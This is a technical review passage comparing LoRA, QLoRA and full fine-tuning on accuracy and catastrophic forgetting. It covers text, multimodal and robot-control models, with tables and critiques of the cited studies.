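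A developer with spare memory can recover part of the lost speed. Keeping a fifth of the linear layers in 16 bits made Islam's training about 5% faster without measurably changing accuracy. Removing the adapters from the lowest layers as well, so that the backward pass could stop early, raised the gain to 11% but lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points. The developer can instead use the memory QLoRA frees to fit a larger batch. Tripling the batch size of the modified OpenVLA raised LoRA's speed from 307 to 384 examples per second.

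### Accuracy on the new task

Full fine-tuning has the clearest advantage over LoRA when the model has a lot to learn. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a text model, with full fine-tuning and with unquantised LoRA, choosing the best learning rate for each. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval. Rank-256 LoRA solved 22.4%, about as many as full fine-tuning had solved after 4 billion tokens. When the training data was mathematical web pages, the best score on school maths problems was 29.3% for full fine-tuning and 20.3% for LoRA.

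With less data, a high enough rank can close the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, rank-256 LoRA reached 49.8% and full fine-tuning 49.7%. LoRA scored only 41.7% at rank 64 and 35.8% at rank 16 after four passes through the data. The gap at rank 64 was smaller in maths, where LoRA scored 62.4% and full fine-tuning 64.2%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English maths problems resemble the model's original training data more closely than code does. On a broad mixture of instructions, even low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

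QLoRA's adapters have the same capacity limits, so a developer who uses rank 16 to save memory may lose accuracy on a difficult task even if quantisation does no harm.

The evidence for multimodal models is thinner and less favourable to adapters. In Kowsher and Chen's unquantised runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, full fine-tuning averaged 72.8% on image questions and LoRA averaged 66.9%. On video questions, the averages were 60.4% and 57.9%. LoRA is sensitive to its settings, so it is hard to tell how much of these gaps a better configuration would remove. The same uncertainty applies to Xie and colleagues' QLoRA run on LLaVA-13B, which finished four points behind full fine-tuning.

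Lin and colleagues appear to compare 16-bit LoRA and QLoRA directly on the 8-billion-parameter multimodal model InternVL2.5. They trained rank-8 adapters for 500 steps on each kind of question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | 16-bit, untuned | 16-bit LoRA | 4-bit, untuned | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, charts | 83.8 | 84.5 | 83.7 | 84.8 |
| DocVQA, documents | 92.0 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
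| InfoVQA, infographics | 69.6 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| TextVQA, text in photographs | 78.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| PMC-VQA, medical images | 48.6 | 52.9 | 48.1 | 52.3 |
| WebSRC, web pages | 76.5 | 87.4 | 67.4 | 84.8 |
| WC-VQA, dishes from around the world | 43.1 | 53.4 | 42.0 | 51.9 |

QLoRA finished 0.9 points behind LoRA on average. Quantisation had lowered the untuned model's score by 2.0 points, so training made up for about half of the loss. The first four tests are weak evidence of how well QLoRA learns, because fine-tuning barely improved the 16-bit model on them. On the last three, QLoRA was behind by 0.6, 2.6 and 1.5 points. The largest gap was on web pages, where quantisation had lowered the untuned model's score the most, but QLoRA scored well above the untuned 16-bit model there.

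QLoRA did much worse on the two larger InternVL2.5 models. It scored 39.0% and 43.6% on a subset of WC-VQA, while the untuned 16-bit models scored 51.0% and 53.6%. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which untuned score belongs to which model, but QLoRA was at least seven points worse either way. Lin and colleagues blame quantisation, although they don't report scores for the untuned 4-bit models, which would be needed to confirm this.

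Quantising the vision encoder may have caused the loss of accuracy. Both larger models have an encoder with nearly 6 billion weights, about twenty times as many as the encoder in the 8-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues probably quantised the encoder as well as the decoder, because QLoRA saved 35 GB on the 26-billion-parameter model, and storing its decoder's roughly 20 billion weights in 4 bits would save at most 30 GB. Keeping the encoder in 16 bits would have used about 8 GB more memory and shown whether quantising it caused the loss.

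## Whether adapters forget less than full fine-tuning, and why

Developers often choose LoRA partly because they expect it to forget less than full fine-tuning. This expectation comes mainly from Biderman and colleagues, who also found that LoRA often learns less. The two findings are hard to separate, because a model also forgets little when training hardly changes it. For example, an adapter trained at a learning rate close to zero would preserve almost all of the model's old abilities but learn almost nothing.

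A fair test therefore compares models that do equally well on the new task. Researchers can save each model several times during training and plot a curve for each method, showing the score on general tests against the score on the new task. If LoRA's curve is higher, LoRA forgets less for the same amount learned. If the curves coincide, a developer could get the same result by stopping full fine-tuning earlier. Most comparisons so far use text models with unquantised weights, so they test LoRA and not QLoRA.

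### Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of raw text (Python code and mathematical web pages) and two sets of questions and answers (about programming and maths). They trained on the question-and-answer sets for up to 16 passes. The LoRA runs applied adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256 to all seven weight matrices in each layer.

To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an event), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so a model cannot fail by answering in the wrong format. Random guessing would score about 33%, because WinoGrande questions have two options and the others usually have four.

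After 16 epochs of programming questions, the average score was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA. The LoRA models had scored about 65% after one epoch, so both methods eventually caused a lot of forgetting, and full fine-tuning left the model not far above chance. After 16 epochs of maths questions, the averages were almost equal, at 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for rank-256 LoRA.

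These figures do not account for how much each method learned. For example, rank-64 LoRA never reached full fine-tuning's best score on programming questions. The next table compares rank-256 LoRA with full fine-tuning at points in training where they scored similarly on the new task.

| Training data | New task, LoRA | New task, full | General tests, LoRA | General tests, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
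| Programming questions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 63.1% | 44.6% |
| Python code | 22.4% | 21.8% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| Maths questions | 60.7% | 60.4% | 60.7% | 59.8% |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3% | 22.4% | 62.0% | 62.9% |

When models trained on programming questions reach similar programming ability, LoRA leads full fine-tuning by 18.5 points on the general tests, about twice its lead after 16 epochs. LoRA needed four epochs to reach this level and full fine-tuning needed eight, but the extra training was not the only reason for the gap, because full fine-tuning was already behind on both measures after four epochs, with 47.0% on programming and 51.2% on the general tests. When the models were trained on raw Python code instead, LoRA's lead was 7.2 points at the end of training but only 1.8 points between models of similar programming ability.

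In maths, full fine-tuning did slightly better overall. At the same general score of 59.9%, it reached 64.1% on maths problems and LoRA reached 62.5%. In training on mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning improved well beyond LoRA's best score with hardly any more forgetting. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for maths. Developers often take a much broader claim from the paper.

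Ordinary safeguards against overfitting also did not match LoRA's advantage on programming questions. Biderman and colleagues tried full fine-tuning with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and with attention dropout, which randomly ignores some attention links during training. Both versions learned and forgot about as much as plain full fine-tuning.

### Two studies of small text encoders

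Shuttleworth and colleagues provide good evidence that LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning while learning the new task about as well. In their RoBERTa runs with α set to twice the rank, most LoRA models reached nearly the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. On all six classification tasks, full fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to predict text like its original training data more than LoRA did.

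*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports a far larger difference. Pandey trained BERT-base, another small text encoder, on four classification tasks in a row and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, measured as the average drop on the first three tasks between the end of training on each one and the end of the sequence.

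But the fully fine-tuned models had the higher average accuracy at the end, at 64.5% against 59.5%. Adding back what each method forgot gives the average accuracy just after training on each task:

full fine-tuning: 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 = 79.4%

LoRA: 59.5 + ¾ × 0.6 = 60.0%

LoRA therefore learned about 19 points less. A model that always gave the most common answer in each of the four test sets would also score about 60% on average, so the LoRA models may have learned very little to forget. One likely reason is that Pandey used the same learning rate, 0.00002, for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high. The adapters also had a rank of only 8 and covered only the query and value matrices.

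Repeating the experiment with RoBERTa gave almost the same pattern, with forgetting of 24.2% and 1.7% and final accuracy of 64.8% and 59.3%. Neither experiment shows how much each method would forget if both had learned equally well.

### Studies in which LoRA did not forget less

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, matched the amount learned very closely. They gave the text model Qwen2.5-1.5B four sets of multiple-choice questions and trained it on the ones it got wrong. They then counted how many of its originally correct answers had become wrong. The table shows the totals across the four sets.

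| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions learned | 549 | 551 |
| Questions forgotten | 703 | 705 |

LoRA forgot slightly less on two of the sets, slightly more on medical questions and almost exactly as much on commonsense questions.

However, the training used plain gradient descent instead of the usual Adam. On MMLU, full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent learned 168 questions and forgot 188. With Adam it learned 647 and forgot 203, but Yang and colleagues did not report a LoRA run with Adam. They also measured forgetting only on questions from the same set as the training questions. Since plain gradient descent spoiled more answers than it corrected, it may mainly have changed how the model chose among the options. The tie may be weak evidence about unrelated abilities.

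*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. To teach the text model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the contents of 178 official clinical guidelines, the researchers had other language models rewrite them as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles and questions with answers, then trained Qwen on the results. They made a smaller dataset with one model and a larger one with four. The general average in the table covers three sets of Brazilian medical questions, a university entrance exam and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

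| Training | Questions on the guidelines | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 79.7% | 68.8% |
| One source model, full | 66.3% | 75.8% | 66.9% |
| One source model, LoRA | 65.2% | 68.6% | 62.8% |
| Four source models, full | 86.3% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| Four source models, LoRA | 77.1% | 65.6% | 61.1% |

With one source model, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned nearly the same amount, but LoRA lost 6.0 points on the general average and full fine-tuning lost 1.9. Full fine-tuning on the larger dataset even forgot less than LoRA on the smaller one, and it scored 21 points higher on the guidelines.

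Abonizio and colleagues do not give the rank or learning rate of these LoRA runs. An unsuitable learning rate could have caused both the weaker learning and the greater forgetting, so the runs are evidence that LoRA can be the worse choice, but not that it would still be worse if well tuned.

### Learning rate, task and data

Learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on GPT-2, a small text model, at a range of learning rates. It reports that for any LoRA model, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned more and forgotten less. Lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning made this possible, because it reduces both learning and forgetting. When each method used the learning rate at which it learned most, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as in the Llama-2 experiments.

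Biderman and colleagues chose their learning rates in that way, for performance on the new task. In the two maths cases, the rate for rank-256 LoRA was four or five times the rate for full fine-tuning. The two rates were equal on raw Python code. On programming questions, LoRA's rate was about twice as high, assuming that full fine-tuning used the best rate from a preliminary search. LoRA had the better trade-off in the two programming cases, where full fine-tuning's rate was higher relative to LoRA's. Four cases are too few to show that the rates caused this, especially as the data differed too.

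The RoBERTa experiments do not fit the pattern. At rank 8, Shuttleworth and colleagues used a LoRA learning rate 15 times that of full fine-tuning, and LoRA still forgot less. It forgot more only when they raised the rate further or trained one model on several tasks in a row. Pandey, who used a LoRA learning rate less than a seventh as high, found the opposite for sequential training.

The task also affected forgetting in the Llama-2 experiments, where programming caused more than maths. Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical web pages contain a lot of ordinary English, which may have helped the model keep its general abilities with either method. Python code contains less ordinary English. LoRA may be more likely to show an advantage when the new data would otherwise move the model far from its original training.

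A broad mixture of data can reduce the difference between the methods. Biderman and colleagues used Tülu-v2-mix, which contains conversations, maths, science and code. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had a general score of 66.0%, slightly higher than LoRA's 64.9% to 65.3%. Full fine-tuning also learned fastest and did best after two epochs, so a developer who stopped there would have had little reason to prefer LoRA for its retention. After six epochs, full fine-tuning's general score had fallen to 62.1%, while rank-16 LoRA scored 65.7%. LoRA's advantage grew over many epochs of training, both in this experiment and on programming questions.

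Even among adapter methods, a low forgetting score can reflect less learning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, some of which involved generating images. But DoRA, a variant that treats the size and direction of the weights separately, scored higher than LoRA on the new task in 10 of 14 comparisons.

### Freezing as an explanation

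The simplest explanation for LoRA's lower forgetting is that it leaves most of the model fixed. Pandey tested this by freezing different proportions of BERT's parameters. With 86.5% or 93.0% frozen, the models forgot about as much as they did under full fine-tuning. Forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% were frozen, and training only the final classifier gave results close to LoRA's. He concludes that freezing matters more than the low rank of the update.

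This result has the same weakness as Pandey's main comparison, since a model with few trainable parameters may forget less because it learned less. A companion test with GPT-2 did measure accuracy. Pandey averaged the model's internal vectors for each of four tasks and measured how similar the averages were (1 means that they point in the same direction). The averages were more similar with the original weights frozen than with full fine-tuning (0.999 against 0.894), but mean accuracy was three points lower (67.1% against 70.1%).

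Freezing the original weights cannot fully explain why adapters sometimes forget less than full fine-tuning, because those weights were also frozen in the LoRA runs that forgot as much or more.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for a further explanation in the structure of the weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition, as LoftQ does, to write each matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

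W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, each piece adds a multiple of u to the output, equal to the strength σ times the component of x along v. The u vectors are at right angles to one another, as are the v vectors. The pieces with the largest strengths affect the output most for typical inputs.

An intruder dimension is a strong direction in the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the directions in the original. The test for it works as follows:

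1. Decompose the original matrix and the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, for example the top ten.
3. Calculate the cosine between each of these and every output direction of the original matrix. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 means that they are at right angles.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if its largest cosine, ignoring the sign, is below a chosen threshold ε.

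A model's total is the sum of the counts for its matrices. The count depends on the threshold ε, so Shuttleworth and colleagues tried a wide range of values.

A direction can be an even mixture of many of the original directions and so closely resemble none of them, even though together they cover the whole space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the original directions has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each one.

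A 4 × 4 example shows how an adapter can create an intruder. Suppose the original matrix has strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 along the four coordinate axes. Training adds 10·vvᵀ, a rank-1 update in which v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The strongest direction of the new matrix is about (0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.43), with a strength of 12.6, and it dominates the output for a typical input. This direction's largest cosine with an original direction is 0.58, so it is an intruder if ε is 0.6.

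LoRA is prone to this because it concentrates its update in a few directions, while full fine-tuning spreads its update much more widely. Biderman and colleagues examined one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix after full fine-tuning on Python code and found that it took more than 1,500 directions to account for 90% of the change.

In Shuttleworth and colleagues' tests, LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but a maths model trained at rank 2,048 had none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced one among the top ten directions. Higher learning rates led to more intruders, as did keeping α at 8 for every rank. Freezing A and training only B led to far fewer, which suggests that they arise partly from multiplying two trained matrices.

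Models with more intruders also forgot more. When Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate and training length of a RoBERTa adapter, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97. Across the Llama-2-7B models, it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task.

### Shrinking the intruders

A correlation could arise simply because long or aggressive training produces both intruders and forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly in models that had finished training. They found the strongest intruder in each matrix and multiplied its strength by a factor λ:

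W_new = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)·σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. Forgetting here is the rise in loss that fine-tuning causes on text like the model's original training data. The table shows the effect of halving the intruders' strength, with both columns giving percentage changes relative to the unmodified fine-tuned model.

| Model and new task | LoRA rank | Accuracy on new task | Forgetting |
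|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, recognising duplicate questions | 8 | −0.6% | −45.0% |
| RoBERTa, logical relations between sentences | 8 | −0.6% | −19.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

Weakening the intruder dimensions usually restored much of the models' ability to predict general text, with little loss on the new task. In the rank-256 maths model, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by 33.3% and accuracy by only 0.1%. Low-rank maths training was an exception, probably because a rank-16 adapter has few directions in which to store what it learns.

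Two checks support the view that intruders cause forgetting. Strengthening them made forgetting worse. Weakening original directions of similar strength also made it worse, so the benefit of weakening intruders did not come simply from weakening strong directions. But weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix, even almost to zero, never removed much more than half of the forgetting. Other intruders may account for some of the rest.

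*VeFA* (2025) objects to using cosines between singular vectors as evidence of forgetting. If fine-tuning changes which direction is strongest, the top directions before and after training will differ, although the model may have lost nothing. This is a sound objection to comparing directions by rank, but it does not apply in the same way to the test above, which compares each new direction with all the old ones. That test has a related problem. If two original directions have almost equal strengths, a tiny change in the weights can turn both by 45 degrees and lower their cosines to 0.71. Direct changes such as those in the table are therefore better evidence of forgetting than a count of intruders.

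Intruder dimensions explain why some adapters forget more than others, but not why LoRA sometimes forgets less than full fine-tuning. In the main RoBERTa experiments, full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA while producing almost no intruder dimensions, so it must cause forgetting in another way, perhaps through many small changes to existing directions. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions caused LoRA's losses in their healthcare models, but they did not check the models for them.

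### Conflicting gradients and the angle between tasks

A more general approach asks whether training on the new task pushes the weights in a direction that harms an old one. Let g_new be the gradient for the new task and g_old the gradient for an old question. After one small step of full fine-tuning with learning rate η, the loss on the old question changes by approximately

−η·(g_old · g_new)

The old loss falls if the gradients broadly agree, rises if they conflict and stays about the same if they are at right angles. Yang and colleagues checked this with full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They took the MMLU questions whose gradients conflicted with those of the training data and split them into thirds by the strength of the conflict. The model forgot 48.9% of the questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 1.4% in the third with the weakest.

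Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a formula for LoRA based on the same geometry. Training on a task produces many gradients, and these span a subspace of the possible weight changes. The formula uses θ, the smallest angle between any direction in the old task's subspace and any direction in the new one's:

forgetting = a·(1 − cos²θ) + b

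Here a and b are constants fitted to the data (a is unrelated to LoRA's α). The term in brackets is 0 when the subspaces share a direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Under this account, the adapter's rank should affect forgetting only when the tasks are similar. Steele estimates the number of directions that matter as the smaller of the rank r and c/(1 − cos θ), where c is another constant. If c = 1, for example, the second quantity is about 66 at an angle of 10 degrees, so raising the rank from 4 to 16 would add directions that matter. At 60 degrees it is only 2, so ranks of 4 and 16 should lead to equal forgetting. The estimate rests on Steele's observation that LoRA's gradients stay close to one effective direction whatever the nominal rank, not on a proof.

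Steele tested the formula on artificial tasks, generating gradient matrices with chosen angles between them, and found a correlation of 0.994 between 1 − cos²θ and forgetting. Changing the rank from 1 to 32 made less than 1% difference.

The fit to real tasks is much weaker. Steele trained unquantised adapters for an image classifier on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in turn, and for RoBERTa on five text tasks in turn.

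| Rank | Forgetting, images | Forgetting, text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| 16 | 12.7% | 10.8% |

The angle between the image tasks was about 60 degrees, so rank should have had little effect, but forgetting rose by more than half between ranks 4 and 8. Results varied considerably between runs, and three ranks are too few to establish how rank affects forgetting. More seriously, the correlation between 1 − cos²θ and forgetting across pairs of image tasks was −0.507, whereas the formula requires a positive correlation. Steele attributes this to differences in difficulty between tasks, and reports a positive correlation in six of seven layers when each is analysed separately.

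The formula also implies that forgetting is greatest when the tasks' gradients are at right angles, even though one small step should cause no forgetting in that case. Steele acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and suggests that more varied tasks may also be easier to forget.

Squaring the cosine also hides whether two gradients agree or conflict. Suppose the new task's gradient is (1, 0) and two old questions have gradients of (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). With η = 0.1, one step lowers the first question's loss by 0.05 and raises the second's by 0.05. But cos²θ is 0.5 for both, so a formula based only on cos²θ cannot distinguish them.

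Steele uses the account to explain why rank did affect forgetting in the Llama-2 experiments, suggesting that instruction-tuning tasks tend to have small angles between them. But the results fit this explanation poorly. After 16 epochs, raising the rank from 16 to 256 lowered the general score by 9.2 points when the model was trained on programming questions and by 2.9 points when it was trained on maths questions. If maths is closer to the model's original training, as Biderman and colleagues suggest, rank should have mattered more for maths. However, nobody measured the angles in those models, and similar data need not produce similar gradients.

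### A threshold in the size of the update

If forgetting depends on how an update interacts with strong existing directions, a small update might cause almost no forgetting while a slightly larger one causes a lot. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, study this mathematically in a much simplified transformer, with a single attention head, the same matrices in every layer and no feed-forward blocks. They treat the tokens' vectors as particles that move as they pass through the layers, with depth as time.

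In this model, the particles gather into clusters. An adapter changes how the particles move, and the displacement of the clusters is a proxy for forgetting. For random adapters, the analysis suggests a threshold in size. If the update is small enough, the particles stay near their original clusters; otherwise, they move towards new ones. There is also a threshold in depth, with the particles following nearly their original paths through the early layers and then diverging because the adapter's effects build up.

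For one symmetric version of the model, Koubbi and colleagues give an explicit condition. Let u₁ be the strongest direction of the value matrix, and let "gap" be the difference between its strength and that of the next strongest. The clusters settle in a predictable direction close to u₁ if

gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖

Here a is how much the adapter strengthens u₁, b is the part of the adapter that turns u₁ towards other directions, and E is the adapter's effect among those other directions. If the gap is 1, a is 0, ‖b‖ is 0.1 and ‖E‖ is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.4 and the condition holds. Tripling the adapter raises the right-hand side to 1.2, and the guarantee fails. An adapter of the same total size that only strengthened u₁ would be harmless. As in the intruder experiments, the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

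The model is too simplified for its thresholds to predict when a real model will start to forget. In experiments with real language models, Koubbi and colleagues did find that larger shifts in the internal vectors went with higher perplexity on a fixed set of general text. But their analysis does not cover how training produces the adapter.

*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update to each layer must be before an intruder appears. On real weight matrices, the prediction was within a factor of two for 82.2% of layers, and forgetting began to rise sharply at about the median predicted threshold. Intruders appeared at somewhat weaker updates than predicted, which the paper attributes partly to how trained adapters align with the original directions. Among updates of equal size, those in layers above their threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those in layers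 below it. Two adapters of the same overall size could therefore cause very different amounts of forgetting, depending on which layers they change most.

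## What is lost after a single fine-tuning run

In a multimodal model, a test question can differ from the training data in picture, wording or both, and an average score over all the questions doesn't show which difference causes problems. Li and colleagues, who argue that preventing forgetting in multimodal models is easier than most researchers assume, tested each combination separately. Their experiments, like the others in this section, seem to have used unquantised weights, so they apply to QLoRA only by analogy.

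### Familiar and new images and questions

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to classify ImageNet photographs by choosing from four labels. To make the questions hard, they used CLIP to find the five wrong labels that best matched each picture, then drew three of them at random. The main runs covered about 1.3 million examples. The tests used every combination of two kinds of image and two kinds of question.

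| | Images like ImageNet | New kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Same question as in training | ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | Flowers, cars and other object collections |
| New questions | ImageWikiQA: facts about the thing shown, such as a species' habitat | MMMU (university-level exam questions) and VMCBench (varied visual questions) |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 80.11% on the ImageNet questions and 61.82% on new questions about new images. The next table gives the ImageNet score after training and the percentage-point change in the score on new questions about new images.

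| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet questions | New images, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole decoder | 0.00001 | 91.56% | −33.64 |
| Whole decoder | 0.000001 | 91.37% | −1.51 |
| LoRA on the decoder, rank 8 | 0.0001 | 91.08% | −2.97 |
| Whole vision encoder | 0.00001 | 91.08% | −2.76 |
| Whole vision encoder | 0.000001 | 90.96% | +0.49 |
| Projector | 0.00001 | 89.68% | −0.26 |
| Projector | 0.000001 | 86.86% | +0.05 |

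Li and colleagues use "full" fine-tuning to mean training the whole decoder while the vision encoder and projector stay frozen. Raising the learning rate for this method improved the ImageNet score by 0.19 points but lost another 32 points on the new material, leaving the model at about 28%, little better than guessing among four options.

LoRA and a lower learning rate each avoided nearly all of that damage. A developer who compared LoRA only with the high-rate run would credit the adapter with protecting the model. The low-rate run learned slightly more than LoRA and forgot slightly less, though a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance. The GPT-2 experiments in the previous section showed the same pattern.

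Training the whole decoder at the low rate also caused little forgetting with other models and subjects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost nothing on new questions about new images, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 3.7 points while gaining 26 on ImageNet. In shorter runs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 18.2% to 84.3% at identifying white blood cells under a microscope and from 25.6% to 51.3% at recognising surgical instruments, and lost less than a point in each case. The result was slightly worse after training on open-ended pathology questions, when the score on MMMU's validation questions fell from 48.4% to 45.0%.

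Nearly all the training questions required a single-letter answer, as did the tests, so a wrong answer format is less likely to have lowered the scores. But a model could lose its ability to write a caption or hold a conversation and still do well on these tests. Zhu and colleagues found damage of that kind when their counting model started to count photos in its captions.

### Familiar images with new questions

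Accuracy on ImageWikiQA, which combines familiar images with new questions, still fell from 53.35% to 42.95% after Li and colleagues trained the whole decoder at the lower learning rate. They also report a drop with LoRA, but show it only in a graph.

One of the paper's tables seems to contradict this, as it lists a change of +1.06 points for the same run on familiar images with new questions. The column heading is probably wrong, because that number nearly matches the change for familiar questions about new images, which another table lists as 86.80% to 87.87%. The appendix gives the training settings but no scores that would confirm this. The ten-point loss is probably real, since the 42.95% figure recurs in a follow-up experiment, but the size of LoRA's loss remains uncertain.

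If the heading is wrong, training the vision encoder at the higher rate lowered accuracy on familiar questions about new images by 9.9 points. The encoder had presumably become better at distinguishing ImageNet's classes but worse at distinguishing types of flower or car.

To find out why the fine-tuned model did badly on ImageWikiQA, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the thing in the picture. For example, if a question asked where the flamingo in a photograph lives, one option would be the obviously wrong answer "flamingo". This change lowered the original model's accuracy from 53.25% to 42.05%, and the fine-tuned model's from 42.95% to 5.55%. The fine-tuned model scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing because it usually chose the class name, as it had learned to do for ImageNet pictures.

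Li and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to one task, not lost its knowledge. The experiment clearly shows overfitting but does not rule out lost knowledge. The class name is not an option in the ordinary test, so the model's tendency to choose it cannot directly explain the original ten-point loss. Briefly retraining the model on some of the questions, as Zheng and colleagues did with text models, would show more directly whether it still knew the facts.

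Mixing other data into the training reduced the forgetting. These runs again trained the whole decoder at the lower rate, without LoRA, but took half of the examples from another dataset. Flower pictures with the usual classification question hardly helped. Questions about text in images helped more, and LLaVA-665K, a broad collection of instructions and answers, helped most. Mixing changed the ImageNet score by no more than about a point. Raising the share of general data to 70% did not help further.

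The variety of the questions therefore seems to matter more than the pictures. The paper describes the remedy as adding a small amount of general data, but that data made up half of a 1.28-million-example run, or 640,000 examples. If the proportion matters rather than the total, a developer with 5,000 task examples might need only 5,000 general ones, though the experiment did not test this.

### Learning to control a robot

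Mixing in general data has worked less well in robot control. Developers train a multimodal model on recordings of robots to turn it into a vision-language-action model, which converts a camera image and an instruction into movements. These outputs are unlike anything in the model's earlier training.

Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, trained two Qwen models on robot recordings and tracked their scores on four general image benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in pictures, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. A model guessing without the pictures would get about half the questions right, so a score near zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The score does not show how much the model could still recognise.

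The training method is a likely reason. In the paper's main models, a separate network reads the decoder's internal vectors and produces the movements, and the loss depends only on those movements. If the POPE experiment used the same design, the decoder could lose its ability to produce words without increasing the loss on the robot data.

Yu and colleagues then mixed robot data with general visual questions in equal parts, and the scores still dropped steeply, so an equal mixture evidently does not always prevent forgetting. Li and colleagues used the same proportion with much better results, but their new task also had text answers, and they had chosen a learning rate that already caused little damage.

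A model can forget how to answer questions and still control a robot competently. In simulation, a robot model built on Qwen3-VL-4B in the standard way put a spoon on a towel in 87.5% of attempts and averaged 55.2% over four tasks. But Yu and colleagues got better control by keeping the general abilities available. They ran a frozen copy of the model alongside the trained one and let the trained copy's attention layers use the frozen copy's keys and values. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this raised the average success rate from 52.5% to 58.4%, but it requires running two models at once. Size alone does not explain the gain, because a single 7-billion-parameter model of the same family scored only 44.8%.

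In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the data instead. They used Google's Gemini to rewrite robot recordings as ordinary text containing a subtask ("move to object"), a rough plan and a list of distances to move in each direction. They trained LoRA adapters on all the linear layers of Gemma-3-12B, a multimodal model, without adding any general data. The table compares the resulting model's scores, in per cent, with those of OpenVLA, an earlier robot model built on the multimodal model Prismatic.

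| Model | MMMU, exams | TextVQA, text in photographs | DocVQA, documents | ChartQA, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, before robot training | 35.0 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| OpenVLA | 26.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, before robot training | 46.0 | 68.9 | 80.6 | 55.1 |
| Gemma with adapters, actions as text | 42.7 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemma with adapters, digits as rare tokens | 45.9 | 64.2 | 74.6 | 41.8 |

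OpenVLA's zeros, like the POPE score, probably mean it lost the ability to answer at all. It scored 0 on the English version of another benchmark, MMBench, but 43.0 on the Chinese version, which would be strange if it had only lost its visual knowledge.

The bottom row of the table shows the results of a test of whether writing the actions as text protects the model. Hancock and colleagues replaced the digits in the actions with the ten tokens that Gemma was least likely to produce, an approach similar to the one many robot models use to encode movements. The model kept most of its general abilities, apart from reading charts, so the researchers credit LoRA with most of the protection. The text format mattered more for controlling the robot. When told to pick up the item above a picture of a cartoon character, a task that needs general knowledge, the model succeeded in 60% of trials with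 actions as text and 30% with rare tokens.

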